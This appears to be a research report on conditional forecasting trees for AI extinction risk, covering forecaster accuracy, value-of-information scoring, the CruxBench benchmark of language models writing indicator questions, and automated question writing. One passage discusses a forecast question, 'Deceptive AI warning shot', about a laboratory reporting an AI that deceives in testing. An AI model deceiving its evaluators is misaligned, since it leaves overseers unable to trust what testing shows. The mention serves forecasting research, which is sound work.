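| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
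| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and these four aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasts also date from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By the time FRI ran its main conditional trees survey in July 2023, the raters had seen GPT-4, and they may have corrected some of the error.

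Forecasters underestimated some technologies, but both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Correcting every P(c) upward would therefore be a mistake. Across all the questions, simply extending the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters, so anyone building a tree should look at the trend before accepting an expert's estimate.

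The Olympiad question was the one popular Metaculus question that McCaslin and colleagues had considered interesting mainly as an indicator, but FRI didn't include it in its surveys for the trees. FRI therefore has no P(U|c) from those raters to compare with their later forecasts, and it missed a chance to test the method five years early.

MMLU is also the knowledge test in "No aligned AGI". When FRI wrote that question, it cited a score of 43.9% for the largest GPT-3 model. The question's alignment conditions are more likely to decide the answer than its ability conditions, but the raters may have thought the opposite if they expected slow progress on such tests.

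### What a wrong P(c) does to a question's score

An error in P(c) causes an error in a question's VOI. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, and puts the chance of extinction at 5% if the event happens and 1.84% if it doesn't. The forecaster's current extinction forecast is then 2%, and the question's POM VOI is 0.9%.

Now suppose that the event really has a 25% chance and the two conditional forecasts are sound. Today's forecast should be

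0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1.84% ≈ 2.6%

and the question's POM VOI rises to 2.6% as well, nearly three times what it was. By underestimating the event, the forecaster both understated the risk of extinction and undervalued the question. A researcher who ranked questions by this person's scores might have discarded it.

The score doesn't keep rising with P(c), because learning that a near-certain event happened tells you little. This may apply to "Deceptive AI warning shot", to which the superforecasters gave a 32% chance. If a laboratory's own report of deception in a test is enough to count, the true chance may have been much higher. Someone who gives an event a 98% chance can't raise their forecast by more than about 2% when it happens without being inconsistent, because P(U|c) can't exceed P(U)/0.98. Yet the superforecasters said that this event would multiply their forecasts by 3.2 on average.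 They were probably imagining something rarer and worse than the minimum that would count.

Researchers could recalculate the scores with better estimates of P(c), for example from a prediction market with enough traders. They would have to keep each person's two conditional forecasts and let P(U) change, as in the example. But correcting different questions would then imply different values of P(U) for the same person, which only that person could reconcile. It would also be wrong to reuse a P(U|c) that someone gave for a dramatic event if a mild event is more likely to produce the "yes".

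### A faster test with baseball

McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying the method on subjects where important questions resolve sooner. FRI has run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, but their report mentions it in only two sentences, without results, and FRI doesn't appear to have published it since.

Researchers could run checks with baseball that are impossible with extinction. The ultimate question could be whether the home team wins, and an indicator could be whether it leads after five innings. Forecasters would give P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) before the game and a new P(U) after the fifth inning, leaving only an hour or two for anything else to change their minds. Over hundreds of games, researchers could see whether forecasters changed their forecasts as much as they had predicted, whether home teams with a lead went on to win as often as forecast, and whether the questions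 with the highest VOI improved the forecasts most.

Good results would show that people can do this kind of reasoning when they have plenty of past games to learn from. They would be weaker evidence about extinction, which has no record of past cases. Bad results would be more informative, because if forecasters can't predict how a lead after five innings will change their minds, there is little reason to trust their predictions of how an AI disaster in 2030 would change their forecast for 2100.

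## Making the method cheaper, and using language models

Repeating FRI's study on another subject, such as nuclear policy, would take a lot of staff time. McCaslin and colleagues consider this labor one of the method's main limitations, and they suggest giving some of the work to crowds or language models. Research from 2026 gives some idea of which parts language models can do.

### Where the hours went

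The 24 interviews took about an hour each. Rating the questions took 80 to 90 hours in total, more than three times as long as the interviews. At 20 minutes per question, the superforecasters needed about 58 hours for the main survey and the follow-up, and the experts needed between 11 and 22 hours for their shorter version. The one-minute round added another ten hours.

McCaslin and colleagues don't report how long it took to write the questions, but it probably took more time than any other step. If each of the 75 questions took three hours of drafting, comments and fact-checking, the total would be 225 hours.

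Experts were happy to spend an hour talking about what would change their minds, but they lost interest at the rating stage, where they had to read somebody else's criteria closely and look up how often similar things had happened. Unlike superforecasters, who do this regularly, most experts have little practice at producing many forecasts quickly.

### FRI's lighter version

For most purposes, McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that cover fewer events and produce only one or two finished questions each. Twenty-four interviews would then produce 24 to 48 questions instead of 75. They also suggest using language models to help with interviews and summarize the results, and paying crowds to write or screen questions. They would keep the full procedure for especially important subjects with large research budgets.

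Shortening the interviews saves the least. Dropping the third date from all 24 interviews would save four to six hours in total, and it could eliminate some of the project's best questions. The two questions that the concerned experts found most informative both had deadlines in 2070.

Writing fewer questions saves much more, but then someone has to decide which events to write up. One way is to follow FRI's interview script, in which the interviewer asks for quick estimates of P(c) and P(U|c) for several events and enters them in a VOI calculator. Quick estimates may be unreliable, since scores from the one-minute round for the 2030 questions barely predicted the scores from slower estimates. Experts may judge their own events more consistently than superforecasters judged other people's, but FRI hasn't tested this.

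Paying a crowd for informative questions also leaves the work of rating them, because someone still has to supply the probabilities that determine who wins the prize.

### How CruxBench scores a model's questions

CruxBench, which researchers at the University of Chicago and FRI completed in September 2026, tests whether language models can come up with informative indicator questions. It avoids the cost of human raters by using prices from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. The price of a "yes" bet serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability. The test has five steps:

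1. Dai and colleagues take a yes-or-no question from Polymarket as the ultimate question and choose a 30-day window at random from the time it was open.
2. The model receives the question and up to ten news articles from before the window. Without searching the web, it writes one indicator question that should resolve within the 30 days. The instructions tell it not to repeat the ultimate question with an earlier deadline.
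3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the news to find the answer and the time at which it became known. A third model checks the time.
4. The researchers compare the average price of the ultimate question in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after. They measure the change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An indicator question that the second model can't resolve scores zero.
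5. The average over all the questions is the model's score.

Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They excluded markets on sports, cryptocurrency and weather, and those with too little trading or hardly any uncertainty left. People who checked a sample of the resolutions agreed with the second model on both the answer and the date 92.6% of the time.

### How one outcome per question can be enough

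The VOI of a question is an average over both possible answers, but only one turns out to be true. If police make an arrest, nobody can observe how the price would have moved without one. The market for the ultimate question also doesn't show how likely traders thought the arrest was. Dai and colleagues therefore can't calculate the VOI of any single question, but they can estimate the average VOI of many.

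Suppose a market held the same beliefs as the forecaster in the earlier example, who puts U at 2% and c at 25% and for whom the VOI is about 0.009 bits. After a "yes", an observer would see the price rise from 2% to 5%, a KL divergence of 0.0235 bits. After a "no", the observer would see it fall to 1%, a divergence of 0.0045 bits. Neither number is the VOI. But if there were 400 questions like this one, about 100 would resolve "yes" and 300 "no", and the average divergence would be

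(100 × 0.0235 + 300 × 0.0045) / 400 ≈ 0.009 bits

which is the VOI. Nobody had to estimate P(c), because the answers occur in roughly the right proportions by themselves. The same reasoning works when the questions differ from one another.

It does require market prices to be right on average, so that the price before an answer equals the average price after it. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 pairs of prices, sorted into ten groups by the earlier price. In every group, the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier price.

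The method works only on averages, so CruxBench can help a researcher choose a model but not a question. Two identical questions could score 0.0235 and 0.0045 just because one event happened and the other didn't.

### What the eight models achieved

The table gives each model's average score. Dai and colleagues also calculated a version that uses the fall in entropy instead of the KL divergence. In theory, both estimate the same VOI.

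| Model | Score from KL divergence (bits) | Score from fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.009 |
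| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.199 |

"Random timing" is the average score for an hour picked at random from the window. It measures how much prices move anyway, and it is nearly half of Claude Opus 4.6's score. "Best moment in hindsight" is the largest movement in each window. No model could be expected to reach it, because some of the largest movements come from surprises or noise.

Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for having tested eight. With the usual correction, Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significantly better. When the scores are based on entropy instead, none of the eight models is significantly better than random timing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, comes fourth. Dai and colleagues reasonably prefer the KL version because it usually varies less by chance. But both versions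 are valid estimates of the same quantity, and they disagree enough to make the order of the models uncertain.

The evidence for a general trend is better. The KL scores correlate at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests of AI ability. Models that were better at forecasting the ultimate questions also tended to write better indicator questions.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the questions help a forecaster. Three other language models forecast each ultimate question from the same news articles, first without help and then with one indicator question and its eventual answer. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. The score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 when the forecasters saw one of Claude Opus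 4.6's questions and its answer.

Real forecasters can't look up next month's news, so this shows only that the answers were worth knowing. Questions from all eight models improved the Brier score, but GPT-5.4's, which came third on the market measure, improved it only modestly. Dai and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were about announcements and stated intentions. Such news can move a market without being good evidence of what will happen.

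### "Arrested" and "arrested and charged"

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket traders bet on whether any would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would publicly identify or arrest at least one suspect by November 15. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether at least one suspect would be both arrested and charged by then.

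On October 25, the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to about 43%. For these rounded prices, the KL formula gives 0.125 bits, close to the 0.135 that Claude's question scored. Formal charges followed four days later, but traders had already reacted to the arrests, so the price hardly moved and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002. The two questions have almost identical wording, and both resolved "yes".

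Dai and colleagues conclude that a model has to choose the right criterion as well as the right event, which is good advice for anyone who wants the earliest possible signal. But the scores exaggerate the difference between the questions, because CruxBench compares the forecast just before an answer with the forecast just after it. Anyone who had learned on October 21 that police would arrest and charge a suspect would also have known there would be an arrest, so at that point the two answers were nearly equally informative. FRI compares *today's* forecast with the one after the answer, which makes more sense for choosing questions years in advance.

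The difference also matters when an event doesn't happen. In 64.2% of cases, the answer was "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline. Traders can see the deadline approaching and adjust their bets over several weeks, so CruxBench's 48-hour window captures little of that adjustment, while FRI's calculation counts all of it.

Another case shows how a weak question can get a high score. Traders were betting on whether NewJeans, a Korean pop group in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3 70B asked whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. A "yes" would tell a forecaster very little, because the statement could just as well have said that they were finished. When news came that the group would return, the price jumped and the question scored 0.502 bits, even though traders were reacting to what the announcement said rather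 than to the fact that someone had made one.

A score of 0.502 on one of the 293 questions adds 0.0017 bits to a model's average, nearly as much as the gap between first and second place.

### What carries over to a tree for 2100

A researcher can't run CruxBench on extinction by 2100, because there is no comparably reliable price. The Manifold markets for FRI's questions have only a handful of traders, and more trading wouldn't fully solve the problem. People who bet on 2100 have to tie up their money for decades, and nobody could collect winnings from a correct bet on extinction. Dai and colleagues also excluded windows in which the price stayed within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, which would rule out a price that stayed near the skeptical superforecasters' 0.25%.

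The scores don't transfer from a market to an extinction forecast either. A market at 24% has about 0.8 bits of uncertainty, so a question worth 0.016 bits removes 2% of it. For someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.25%, 0.016 bits would be nearly two-thirds of their total uncertainty.

The short windows also change the task. A model given an article about a burglary can predict that an arrest may come within the month. To find a good indicator for 2050, it would have to come up with institutions and technologies that no news article describes, so it might do well at one task and badly at the other.

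Other news can move a price even within 48 hours. Dai and colleagues assume that the answer to the indicator question is usually the main news in that period, but they acknowledge they can't cleanly separate its effect from everything else. That assumption wouldn't hold over the years between FRI's survey and its 2030 deadlines.

When the ultimate question resolved "yes", 32.4% of the indicator questions had also resolved "yes", compared with 29.5% when it resolved "no". The difference is too small to distinguish from zero, but it is hard to interpret because a good indicator can also make the ultimate outcome *less* likely, and such indicators cancel out the others in this comparison. For the top three models, the difference was 11 to 12 percentage points.

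Dai and colleagues haven't scored models newer than the eight in the table. All the Polymarket questions had resolved by March 2026, so a newer model might have learned the outcomes in training. The correlation with general ability suggests that newer models would do better, but testing this would require questions that are still open.

The lesson about wording carries over best. Among pairs of indicator questions with very similar wording, 24% resolved differently. When both questions in such a pair included a number as a threshold, the numbers differed 84% of the time. FRI's writers also had to choose thresholds, for example when they decided how much purchasing AI would have to do. A group could ask several models to draft each question and then have people compare the thresholds, which is less work than writing the questions from scratch.

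### Writing questions automatically

A question needs both a promising event and criteria that someone can apply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes complete questions without human help. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters.

The system starts from a text such as a news article. A language model that can search the web drafts up to seven rough questions about it, and another model adds precise criteria. Other models then rate each question on quality, ambiguity, and whether an AI will be able to find the answer. Like FRI's template, this process separates drafting from criticism. The system kept only questions with the highest rating on all three measures and removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 of 14,073 drafts.

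An experienced forecaster checked 100 of these questions and found three that nobody could resolve properly. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions are valid, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. But the questions ran for three months at most, while FRI's have to last for years or decades, which gives data sources more time to disappear and definitions more time to go out of date.

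A second system resolved the questions and made four errors in the same sample of 100. It had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with obscure events that nobody would report if they didn't happen. A person with help from AI took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question.

None of this shows that the questions are informative about anything else. One is whether Coco Gauff will be named tennis player of the year. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of them and rejected 37, mostly because they were trivial or uninteresting rather than ambiguous.

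One side experiment comes closer to what a tree needs. For 500 of the questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues call this significant, although the improvement appeared in 94.4% of their resampled data sets, slightly below the usual 95%. With the subquestions, Gemini also had more research to read, some of it two days newer. Extra research on subquestions not chosen for their informativeness might have improved its forecasts as much.

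Researchers building on FRI's work could give such a system their interview notes instead of news articles. The notes would help because Bosse and colleagues found that models without a starting text tend to repeat themselves or choose topics too broad to resolve. The filter would need to change, though, because it keeps only questions whose answers an AI can look up. It would probably reject the concerned experts' top question, "No aligned AGI", which depends on a panel and a survey that don't exist yet.

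### Whether models can do the rating

Participants spent most of their time rating questions, so a model that could do this well would save much of that time. On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now close to the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a Metaculus tournament by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals did better than every AI system. These results suggest that a model could give a reasonable P(c), at least for events in the near future.

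There is much less reason to trust a model's P(U|c). According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with FRI researchers, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually. FRI is working on a new test that should measure this ability better.

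If models improve, they could also remove the limit on tree size. FRI asked about only four questions together because all 13 would have produced far too many scenarios for a person to rate. A model could rate them all quickly, and software could check its answers for contradictions.

But the finished tree would show which events would change the model's forecast, while FRI wanted to know what would change people's minds. FRI's stand-ins had failed to predict which 2030 questions the concerned experts would value, and a model imitating those experts could make the same mistake. Real experts would therefore still have to rate at least a random sample of the questions.
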